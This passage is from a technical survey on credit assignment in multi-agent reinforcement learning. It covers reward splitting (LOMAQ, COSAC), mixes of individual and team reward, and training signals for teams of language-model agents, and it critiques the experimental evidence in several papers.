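Zohar and colleagues show the potential gain from small groups in a simplified one-step problem. They bound the total reward a learner loses while learning. With *n* agents and *K* actions each, the bound grows with the square root of *K<sup>n</sup>* for one large group and with the square root of *nK* for groups of one. For 15 agents with two actions each, *K<sup>n</sup>* is 32,768 and *nK* is 30. The comparison favors small groups because the learner with one large group doesn't use the fact that the rewards add up.

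The requirement on *F<sub>J</sub>* fails when agents' interests conflict. In the earlier traffic example, releasing the whole queue raises light A's reward from 0.8 to 1 but cuts light B's from 1 to 0.5. If each light is its own group, fitting A's rewards requires a higher utility for releasing the queue, and fitting B's requires a lower one. Training cannot do both, and it minimises the total squared prediction error. Predicting 0.9 for A whether or not the whole queue is released gives an error of 0.02, while predicting 0.75 for B in both cases gives 0.125. Training therefore assigns releasing the queue the lower utility, which fits B's rewards and is also better for the team.

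The compromise can also favour an action that harms the team. Suppose an action raises one agent's reward by 1 but lowers each of ten neighbours' rewards by 0.2, so the team loses 1. Ignoring the agent's gain gives a squared error of 0.5, but ignoring all ten losses gives 0.2, so training would favour the action. Putting all the affected agents in one group removes the conflict but slows learning somewhat.

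The longer version of the paper, *Locality Matters* (2021), tests such a conflict on a small example. Two agents each choose between two actions, and switching to the second action raises one agent's reward but can lower the other's. With both agents in one group, LOMAQ learned the team's values almost exactly. With separate groups, it still ranked the best joint action first, but it predicted about 1.24 for one agent's reward whatever the agents did. The true values for the four joint actions were 2, 1, 1 and 1.

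### LOMAQ's tests

Zohar and colleagues tested LOMAQ on two tasks with 15 agents, each in its own group. In the first, springs connect neighbouring carts in a row, and each cart earns 1 for every time step it keeps a pole balanced. In the second, agents move within overlapping regions, and the team earns 1 for every landmark an agent covers.

| | Learning speed | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
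| Independent Q-learning, local reward | Fast | Worse than LOMAQ |
| Cooperative methods using global reward | Slow | Worse than LOMAQ |
| LOMAQ, local rewards given | Fastest | Best |
| LOMAQ, split learned from the global reward | Slightly behind | Same as with local rewards given |

In an experiment that tracked scores directly, independent learners with local reward improved quickly and then levelled off at too low a score. Panait and Luke's survey attributes the same finding to Balch. LOMAQ used the same local rewards and kept improving, so the low final score came from each agent maximizing only its own reward, not from the per-agent information. Zohar and colleagues reported learning curves from three runs per method, too few to estimate the gains precisely.

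LOMAQ can also learn the split. A network estimates each agent's reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the program adjusts it to minimise

$$\Big(\sum_i r_i(s_i, a_i) - r_{\text{global}}\Big)^2$$

It ignores the estimates whenever their sum is wrong by 1.5 or more, which is 0.1 per agent.

The short delay in learning the split does not contradict Bagnell and Ng's lower bound for learners that see only the team reward, because that bound depends on every agent having its own right action. In Zohar and colleagues' tests, the 15 agents were all alike and shared one reward network, so the program had to learn only one function.

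On the cart task, including more neighbours in each *F<sub>J</sub>* made learning slightly slower but the final policy slightly better. The method has no convergence proof, and the designer has to supply the graph of which agents influence each other.

### Rewards that do not add up

On the landmark task, a landmark gives a reward of only 1 even when two agents cover it, so the team reward is not a sum of separate contributions. Zohar and colleagues avoided this problem in the main test by letting each agent see how many others shared its landmark. An agent's share can then be 1 divided by the number of agents there.

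They separately showed a case without that information, with two agents and one landmark. The learned split estimated a reward of 1 for each agent standing on the landmark, whether or not the other had already covered it, so it predicted a total of 2 when both were there. If there were a second landmark, neither agent would have a reason to move to it.

Adding a reward term for the pair solves the prediction problem, but when Zohar and colleagues let the network use this term freely, it accounted for the whole team reward and the individual terms were zero. Penalising the pair term made the individual terms informative again, but a split that predicts the team reward perfectly can still give an agent a bad incentive. Suppose each agent's term is 1 and the pair term is −1, divided equally between the two agents. An agent that joins a covered landmark then receives 0.5, although the team gains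 nothing.

*COSAC* (2026) finds the best additive split by a single regression. Each row of a matrix Ψ records one trial, with a 1 for every agent's chosen action and a 0 for every other action. If *r* is the list of team rewards, the estimated contributions are

$$\hat\varphi = (\lambda I + \Psi^{\top}\Psi)^{-1}\Psi^{\top} r$$

where λ is a small constant that steadies the estimates for rarely tried actions. The method needs no trials beyond those the agents have already run.

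How well such a split works depends on how close the team reward is to a sum of per-agent terms. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) measures this by the error that remains after fitting the best additive split. The table gives the root-mean-square error for three two-agent examples in which all four combinations of choices are equally common.

| Example | Team reward when 0, 1 or 2 agents take the action | Best additive fit | Remaining error |
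|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing ahead at the bridge | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 0 |
| Standing on one landmark | 0, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Choosing the second action in the matching game | 10, 0, 10 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

At the bridge, the estimated share is 1 lower for pushing than for yielding, so it favours yielding, whereas a robot's own deliveries favour pushing. The regression starts from the team's total, so an agent's estimated share includes its immediate effect on its teammates. In this respect, it can be better than a directly observed local reward. In the matching game, however, the estimated share contains no information.

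The fit also depends on how often each combination occurs. If the two agents are almost never on the landmark together, the best fit approaches 0, 1 and 2, like the split Zohar and colleagues found. The mix of data changes as the agents' policies change, so a split that was accurate early in training can become wrong later.

### Robot teams with group rewards

*Learning Multi-Robot Coordination through Locality-Based Factorized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Shek, Bedi and colleagues, 2025) extends LOMAQ to robots that observe only a reward for their own group. Its method, Loc-FACMAC, takes the group rewards as given and learns which robots influence each other. It also gives each robot a separate policy network, which the central program trains on the combined value of all the groups.

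To find the influences, Shek and colleagues train each robot's value function with information about one other robot. They then measure how much the value varies with the other robot's action. If the variation exceeds a threshold, they link the two robots. On the cart task, this correctly linked each cart to its immediate neighbours. The procedure considers every ordered pair, or 132 pairs for 12 robots, so a full count of the trials needed should include this stage.

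The experiments used teams of six carts, nine robots covering landmarks, and 12 robots in a hallway. In the hallway, a group earned 1 only if all its members reached the goal at the same time. Over five runs per method, Loc-FACMAC did better than LOMAQ, QMIX and a similar method trained on global reward, by up to 108 percent.

The hallway test also varied how finely the reward was divided, using the same learning method throughout. Agents performed best with a separate reward for each of the five real groups and worse with two large groups or one. More detailed reward information helped even though the agents always aimed to maximize the team's total reward.

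Le and Ta use the graph of influences to decide when to start counting a teammate's reward. If agent *j*'s action cannot affect agent *i* for three steps, *i*'s rewards before then are only noise to *j*, so the method leaves them out. If the graph is correct, this does not change *j*'s average gradient. Their bound on the number of samples needed falls by a factor of *N* when *N* agents never affect one another, but barely falls when every agent can quickly affect every other.

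Some mistakes in such a graph are worse than others. An unnecessary link gives the agent rewards it cannot influence, which adds noise and slows learning. If a link is missing, the agent doesn't receive some of the rewards it does influence, so it may quickly learn to ignore harm to a teammate. A designer who is unsure about a link should probably keep it.

### Learning speed when the split is wrong

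An error in an agent's estimated share slows learning if it is unrelated to the agent's choice, but can change which action the agent learns if it favours one action over another. In the coin-flip team, the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one. A split that overstates the wrong action's value by 2 makes that action look 1 better than the right one, and more trials reinforce the mistake.

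To test how errors affect difference rewards, Castellini and colleagues added noise to the rewards used for the subtracted term. Noise that was equally likely to raise or lower each value mostly cancelled out. Replacing some of the rewards with zeros caused larger errors, especially on the landmark task, where nearly every step carries a reward. The test measured how accurate the difference rewards were, not how long agents took to learn from them.

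Training runs by Castellini and colleagues suggest that estimates of each agent's share can also become accurate too late to improve the policies. On the landmark task, the reward network's errors in situations the agents rarely visited grew with team size. The researchers suspect that the policies settled before the network had learned the rewards well, and that better estimates could no longer change them. On the prey task with five or eight agents, COMA did worse than independent learners that used the plain team reward.

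*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods on 25 tasks and found similar failures. COMA was among the weakest methods, and its estimates of each agent's contribution were very noisy. In a warehouse task where four robots earned a reward only for completed deliveries, COMA scored 1.2. A similar method with a central critic but no per-agent comparison scored 32.5, and independent learners of the same general type scored 26.3.

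Value decomposition scored only 0.8 in the warehouse, but independent Q-learning, which doesn't split the reward, scored 0.7. Both rely on Q-learning, so splitting may not have caused the low score. A foraging task with four agents and three items gives clearer evidence against splitting. Within the same number of steps, independent Q-learning scored 0.54 out of 1, value decomposition 0.38 and QMIX 0.15. The first two confidence intervals overlap, but QMIX was clearly worse.

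On a pursuit task with dense rewards, the order reversed. Independent Q-learning scored 22.2, value decomposition 24.5 and QMIX 31.2. Papoudakis and colleagues think the plain sum was too simple for the interactions in this group of tasks. Value decomposition still did at least about as well on these tasks as learning without a split.

None of these experiments varied the error in the agents' shares of the reward by a known amount and counted the trials needed to reach a fixed score. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a setup that could make such a test easier. The setup keeps the learning method fixed and lets each agent learn from its own reward, so a designer can measure how a reward program divides credit among the agents and then change the division.

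## Mixing individual and team reward, from simulated games to language-model agents

Estimating an agent's share of a team reward takes extra machinery, such as value decomposition or a counterfactual baseline. If the agents already have local rewards, a designer can pay each one partly for its own result and partly for the team's. With a weight *w* on its own reward, agent *i* receives

$$R_i = w\,r_i + (1-w)\,G$$

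When individual and team reward are mixed, a weight of 1 on the individual reward gives local reward, and a weight of 0 gives global reward. Matarić's social reward, which gave a robot part of what its neighbours earned, was a forerunner of this mixture. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) calls the mixture the simplest way to balance selfish and social rewards. Its example is self-driving cars, which have their own interests but must not endanger other cars.

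### What the weight changes

In the coin-flip team, an agent's right action adds 1 to its own reward and 1 to the team's total, so it adds 1 to the mixture whatever the weight. Its teammates affect only the team term, so the mixture shrinks their noise by a factor of 1 − *w*. The number of times an agent must try each action falls with the square of that factor:

$$m \ge 2(n-1)(1-w)^2$$

In the version where the rewarding action harms the team, it raises the agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the team's total by 1, so the mixed reward changes by 2*w* − 1.

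The table gives the tries of each action that an agent needs in a team of 100.

| Weight on own reward | Own and team reward agree | Own and team reward conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 198, learns the harmless action |
| 0.25 | 112 | 446, learns the harmless action |
| 0.5 | 50 | Cannot tell the actions apart |
| 0.75 | 13 | 50, learns the harmful action |
| 1 | 1 | 1, learns the harmful action |

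When the rewards agree, equal weights cut the number of trials needed by three-quarters. When they conflict, a weight of 0.25 keeps the incentive correct but more than doubles the trials, because the individual reward cancels half the difference the agent has to detect. A conflicting individual reward can therefore worsen both the incentive and the speed of learning, rather than trading one for the other.

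Many tasks combine the two cases. A foraging robot's interests agree with the team's while it is learning to carry objects to the bin, but may conflict with them once it has to give way at a bridge. Early in training, when teammates act almost at random, the robot can learn to carry from the individual term. As the teammates' behavior becomes more stable, the team term becomes less noisy, and the robot can then learn to give way if *w* is low enough.

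The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the two rewards. If *G* is the team's average instead of its total, the harmful action lowers *G* by only 0.01 in a team of 100. Any weight above about 1 percent on the agent's own reward then favours the harmful action.

Leaving out distant rewards can help a learner considerably when interests mostly agree. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of 196 traffic signals, signals that learned from every intersection's reward hardly improved, while those that learned from nearby rewards improved steadily. At the end of training, the signals using every reward had a 36 percent worse team return and an average waiting time 3.7 times as long. The size of the neighbourhood made little difference, probably because a signal's own queue already reflected most of the effect of its actions.

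### Selfish preferences in a hunting team

Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much selfishness a team can tolerate. Suppose an agent could gain *d* in its own reward by abandoning the team's best joint action, and the team would lose *L*. The agent has no reason to leave as long as *wd* is less than (1 − *w*)*L*, or

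$$w < \frac{L}{L+d}$$

At the narrow bridge, pushing raises a robot's own reward by 1 and lowers the team's by 1, so any weight on individual reward below one-half is safe. If every agent meets this condition for every alternative action, the team's best joint action is a Nash equilibrium, though the agents may still settle on a worse equilibrium.

On this analysis, selfishness can at best do no harm, but in the experiments it helped. Four predators chased one prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around, and could catch it only by surrounding it on all four sides. The team received +1 for a capture and −1 if 100 steps passed without one. Each predator also received an individual reward for following its preferred way of hunting.

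Durugkar and colleagues used 34 training runs to search for the best weights. The best team had weights of 0.85, 0.91, 0.81 and 0.65 on the individual rewards and caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest baseline. In a second task, four agents each played one note at a time and had to form valid chords. The best weights there were 0.02, 0.31, 0.05 and 0.51, and the score was more than three times that of agents trained on the team reward alone.

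Balch's local rewards were for what an agent achieved, whereas these were for imitating a policy. Three of the four hunting policies could already catch the prey, and agents practised imitating their preferred policy before training began. An agent therefore received frequent guidance towards a working solution, while the team reward arrived only at the end of a hunt. Much of the gain may have come from this guidance, as it did when Devlin and colleagues' potentials directed agents to the right section of the beach.

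Guidance cannot fully explain the benefit, because giving the individual reward some weight helped even when the preferred policy was to move at random. Teams trained this way did worse overall but still beat teams trained on the team reward alone. Rewarding random movement may have kept the predators exploring for longer.

Durugkar and colleagues say that some mixtures led to faster improvement and better final performance. Their main comparison uses scores at the end of training, which are better evidence about final performance than about speed. Picking the best of 34 noisy runs also tends to exaggerate the winner's advantage. The experiments show that the best weighting of individual and team reward depends heavily on the task, since the hunters did best with mostly individual reward and three of the four musicians with mostly team reward.

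### Why a small team can beat a large one

Another way to mix rewards is to let agents share them within small teams. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, gave every member of a team of *n* the average of its members' rewards:

$$TR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{team}} r_j$$

In a team of two, half of what an agent receives is its own reward. In a team of 16, only a sixteenth is.

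The simplest environment Radke and colleagues used has four places. One gives a reward of 1, but only after an agent has visited a switch, which has to be reset after each reward. The switch gives no reward, and the other two places are useless. They trained Q-learning agents for 1,000 episodes and repeated each run 50 times. A single agent achieved 25.2 percent of the best possible reward for its team size, and a pair achieved 66.5 percent. Larger teams did worse than the pair, and their agents' Q-values for different actions became almost equal.

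Radke and colleagues explain the rise and the fall separately. The rise comes from work that pays off somewhere else. An agent alone receives nothing at the switch, but an agent with teammates receives a share whenever one of them collects a reward. If each teammate is outside the paying place with probability ζ, the chance that at least one is inside is

$$1 - \zeta^{\,n-1}$$

When agents move at random among four places, ζ is 3/4, so the chance is 25 percent with one teammate and 58 percent with three.

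This argument is incomplete, because the agent would receive the same share while standing in a useless place. It has to learn that its teammates earn more after it goes to the switch before it will prefer going there. Reward sharing makes this possible because the agent's reward now includes the results of its work at the switch.

The fall comes from credit assignment. As a team grows, its average reward varies less, and Radke and colleagues conclude that the information in the reward shrinks to zero. In their proof, they treat the average as a bell curve and say that its entropy approaches zero as the curve narrows, but the formula they use goes to minus infinity. For rewards that come in whole units, like those in the four-place task, the entropy need not shrink. In the coin-flip team, the entropy of the total reward grows from 1.5 bits with two agents to about 4.4 bits with 100, and dividing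 the total by *n* to get the average doesn't change it.

The information about any one agent's choice does shrink as the team grows. On each trial, local reward gives an agent 1 bit about its own coin flip, while the team reward gives it 0.5 bits in a team of two and about 0.007 bits in a team of 100. Radke and colleagues' conclusion that large teams make credit assignment harder therefore still holds. But the information stays above zero for a team of any fixed size, so their stronger suggestion, that agents in a large team may be unable to learn however long they train, does not follow from this argument.

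They found the same rise and fall in two richer environments:

- **Cleanup:** agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, which pays nothing. Teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them worked on the same stretch of river.
- **Neural MMO:** agents gather food and water and are paid for raising whichever is lower. A single agent earned nothing. Teams of two to four did best, and agents in larger teams got in one another's way.

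In all three of these environments, the team was the whole population, so a team of one was an agent alone. A larger team also meant more agents to do the work, more crowding and more agents changing their behavior at once as they learned. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of sharing rewards. The score was also an average per member, which can fall while the team's total rises.

A fourth experiment kept the population at 30 and changed only the team size. Agents met in pairs, and each chose whether to give up 1 point of reward so that the other would gain 5. Without teams, they learned never to do this. With one teammate each, they learned to cooperate widely, although they met that teammate only 3 percent of the time. When all 30 shared one reward, they behaved almost at random and earned close to 2 points per meeting, half of what they would have earned with full cooperation.

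Every gift raised the shared reward in the single team of 30, so the team had the right incentive, and its failure is good evidence for the credit assignment problem. The pairs' success is harder to explain, because a gift to an outsider takes 1 from the giver's team and returns nothing directly. Reward sharing therefore gave the pairs no clear reason to cooperate with strangers. Radke and colleagues suggest that agents learned the value of cooperating with their teammate and carried the habit over to outsiders.

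### Learned rewards on three landmarks

An agent can also try to learn an individual reward and add it to the environment's reward. Akella tested this on a task where three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent had a small neural network that produced an extra reward from the agent's observations. Akella compared these agents with independent learners and with agents trained with a central critic. Each method had three training runs of 5,000 episodes, with 25 steps per episode.

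| | Average return | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned individual rewards | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| Independent learners | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Central critic | 1.92 | 0.273 |

The centrally trained team earned by far the highest return, yet it covered the fewest landmarks. Akella attributes this to its agents learning complementary positions that keep distances small, while the other agents greedily chased the nearest landmark. Agents that hover just short of the landmarks could have both small distances and low coverage.

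But that cannot produce a positive return, because the environment's own reward subtracts distances and collisions and so is never above zero. The 1.92 must include the bonuses that Akella added, which were 0.5 for each covered landmark and a further amount for being close to one. Akella also reports that the centrally trained agents' returns began anywhere from about −20 to +19 in different runs, so some of these teams scored far higher before training than the trained teams did at the end.

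According to the text, the independent learners received the same bonuses. If so, their higher coverage should have earned them about 8.6 points more from landmarks over 25 steps, and their proximity bonuses would have to be much smaller for them to finish 25 points behind. A simpler explanation is that the returns measure different things, with some perhaps including the bonuses and others not. Until somebody scores all three teams with the environment's own reward, the 26-point gap is not evidence that central training worked better. Central training did worse on coverage.

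Even if the returns were comparable, the experiment would not show how individual reward compares with team reward. The central and independent learners had the same stated reward but differed in their critics, learning rates and number of updates per batch. The only comparison that changes the reward is between the independent learners and those with learned rewards, and the difference of 1.01 was not statistically significant. The text and the table of settings are inconsistent about whether the agents with learned rewards also received the landmark bonus, so that comparison may have changed two things.

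### Language-model teams with one shared reward

Developers who train teams of language-model agents face the same choice between individual and team reward. The agents discuss a problem or divide up a job, and a checker scores the result. Many developers give every agent the team's score.

*s$^3$* (2026) describes a typical version. Eight separate teams attempt the same problem, and every member of team *q* learns from how its team's reward *R<sub>q</sub>* compares with the others:

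$$A_q = \frac{R_q - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here *R̄* and σ<sub>*R*</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If *A<sub>q</sub>* is positive, training raises the probability of everything the team's agents wrote. Comparing teams on the same problem removes the noise from differences in problem difficulty, but not the noise from teammates. An agent that made a mistake still gets positive credit if its teammates corrected the answer.

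This can be enough for large teams to improve. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained an organisation in which a lead agent hires up to eight specialists, without estimating any agent's contribution. The average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent over 200 training steps. All nine agents used the same model weights, so training did not have to find a separate policy for each one. That makes the problem easier than the one behind Bagnell and Ng's lower bound, in which each agent has its own correct action. The result shows that agents can improve without individual reward, though individual reward might have made progress faster.

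### A controlled test of speed

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared shared reward with two individual signals. Their agents were copies of a small language model, each with its own trainable add-on, and worked on grade-school math problems. Every agent proposed an answer, a router picked one, and a grader scored only that answer, as 1 or 0.

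Under the individual signal, called winner-take-all, only the agent whose answer the router picked receives the reward. This resembles Balch's soccer reward, which credited only the robot nearest the ball. The other signal, a difference reward, subtracts the reward the team could expect if the router had to choose among the other agents' answers.

Ben-Gal and Tong illustrate the signals with two agents and a router that picks agent 1's answer 80 percent of the time. The table gives agent 1's average signal.

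| Correct answers | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2's | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing, but winner-take-all still gives it a reward of 0.8. An agent can therefore gain by making its answers more attractive to the router, even if it only displaces an equally good answer. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the error in the agent's learning signal comes exactly from the reward it takes away from competitors. In all eight small systems where they could calculate every update exactly, winner-take-all ended below shared reward.

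In training, only the picked answer received a grade, so they had to estimate each answer's contribution. They rated each answer by how many other answers to the same problem gave the same number, then used the one grade to correct these ratings.

With three agents, the choice of signal made no reliable difference. Over seven runs of 500 updates, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points under shared reward and by 3.3 and 3.4 points under two versions of the contribution signal.

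They then trained teams of nine. For two of the three roles in each team, they made three identical copies of an agent and trained each copy on a different signal, so that all three faced the same problems and had the same luck with teammates. The router picked answers at random, which removed winner-take-all's bad incentive. All three signals then pointed in the same direction on average and differed only in noise.

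| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 points | +2.1 points | +4.6 points |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 points | +6.5 points | +4.9 points |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 points, 4 of 10 copies collapsed | +2.4 points, 1 of 10 collapsed | +8.3 points, none collapsed |

The copy with the contribution signal beat the copy with shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, as Ben-Gal and Tong had predicted in writing before training. It beat the winner-take-all copy in 21 of 30, which could be chance. The contribution signal also tolerated a learning rate twice as high. With each signal at its best rate, the contribution signal gained 5.5 points more than shared reward, though the uncertainty range is 0.1 to 20 points.

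This is unusually clear evidence that individual information speeds learning, because the design separates the effect of noise from that of incentive. At the lowest learning rate, no copy collapsed under any signal, and the contribution copies still improved far more in the same 500 updates. "Faster" here means a larger gain after a fixed amount of training. Ben-Gal and Tong did not count the updates needed to reach a given accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether copies trained on shared reward would eventually catch up.

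The advantage may not carry over to the most common training methods. When Ben-Gal and Tong divided the rewards by their standard deviation, as *s$^3$* does, one version of the contribution signal went from less noisy than shared reward to almost twice as noisy. The agents in the nine-agent test also didn't interact, since each wrote its answer without seeing the others' and the router ignored what they wrote.

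### Individual, team and mixed rewards for language models

Several of these experiments on language-model teams compare final results, but none measures how long the same agents take to reach the same accuracy under individual, team and mixed reward.

*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) reports that replacing the joint reward with a purely individual one lowered a writing team's score for structure and style from 98.7 to 94.0 percent. The team also needed 12.1 turns to finish instead of 8.3. These turn counts appear to measure how quickly the trained team completes a task, not how quickly it learned.

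Signals based on each agent's contribution had mixed results. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, these signals raised a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 57.8 to 59.2 percent compared with shared reward, but lowered a larger model's from 87.0 to 84.4. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) studied a planner that hands subtasks to workers. Accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 47.0 percent to 47.6 when only the planner received contribution-based credit, to 48.0 when only the workers did, and to 50.8 when both did.

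Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, trained three agents to label tweets as sexist or not, each in the way that one group of human annotators would. An agent's individual reward was 1 if its label matched its own group's, and the team reward was 1 if the agents' majority vote matched the majority of all the annotators. The researchers tried weights of 1, 0.83, 0.67 and 0.5 on the individual reward. Accuracy was highest, at 90.3 percent, with a weight of 0.83, and they conclude that a small team weight is best.

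Mohammadi and colleagues' training rule undermines that conclusion. The rule kept an answer for further training if its mixed reward was at least 0.5. At any individual weight above 0.5, an answer passes if it matches the agent's own group and fails if it doesn't, whether or not it matches the team's target. The individual weights 1, 0.83 and 0.67 therefore select the same kinds of answers, and the team reward has no effect until the two weights are equal. The 0.4-point gain from lowering the individual weight from 1 to 0.83 amounts to one or two of the 342 test tweets and is probably chance.

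In other mixtures, the individual term does not measure an agent's contribution. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a weighted team reward to a local one, and in its simplest version the local reward depends only on whether an agent's output has a valid format. Such a reward can help agents avoid unusable answers early in training.

*COSAC* comes closer to measuring speed in a mixed setting. Its agents answer science questions in turn, and the team's reward is based on individual correctness, agreement on the correct answer, or an equal mix of the two. For each setting, it reports the final reward and the area under the learning curve. Its method of estimating each agent's credit had the largest area in all three settings, most clearly when success depended on agreement. This supports using individual credit within each setting, but the areas cannot be compared across settings to find which makes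 learning fastest, because changing the mix also changes the reward being plotted.
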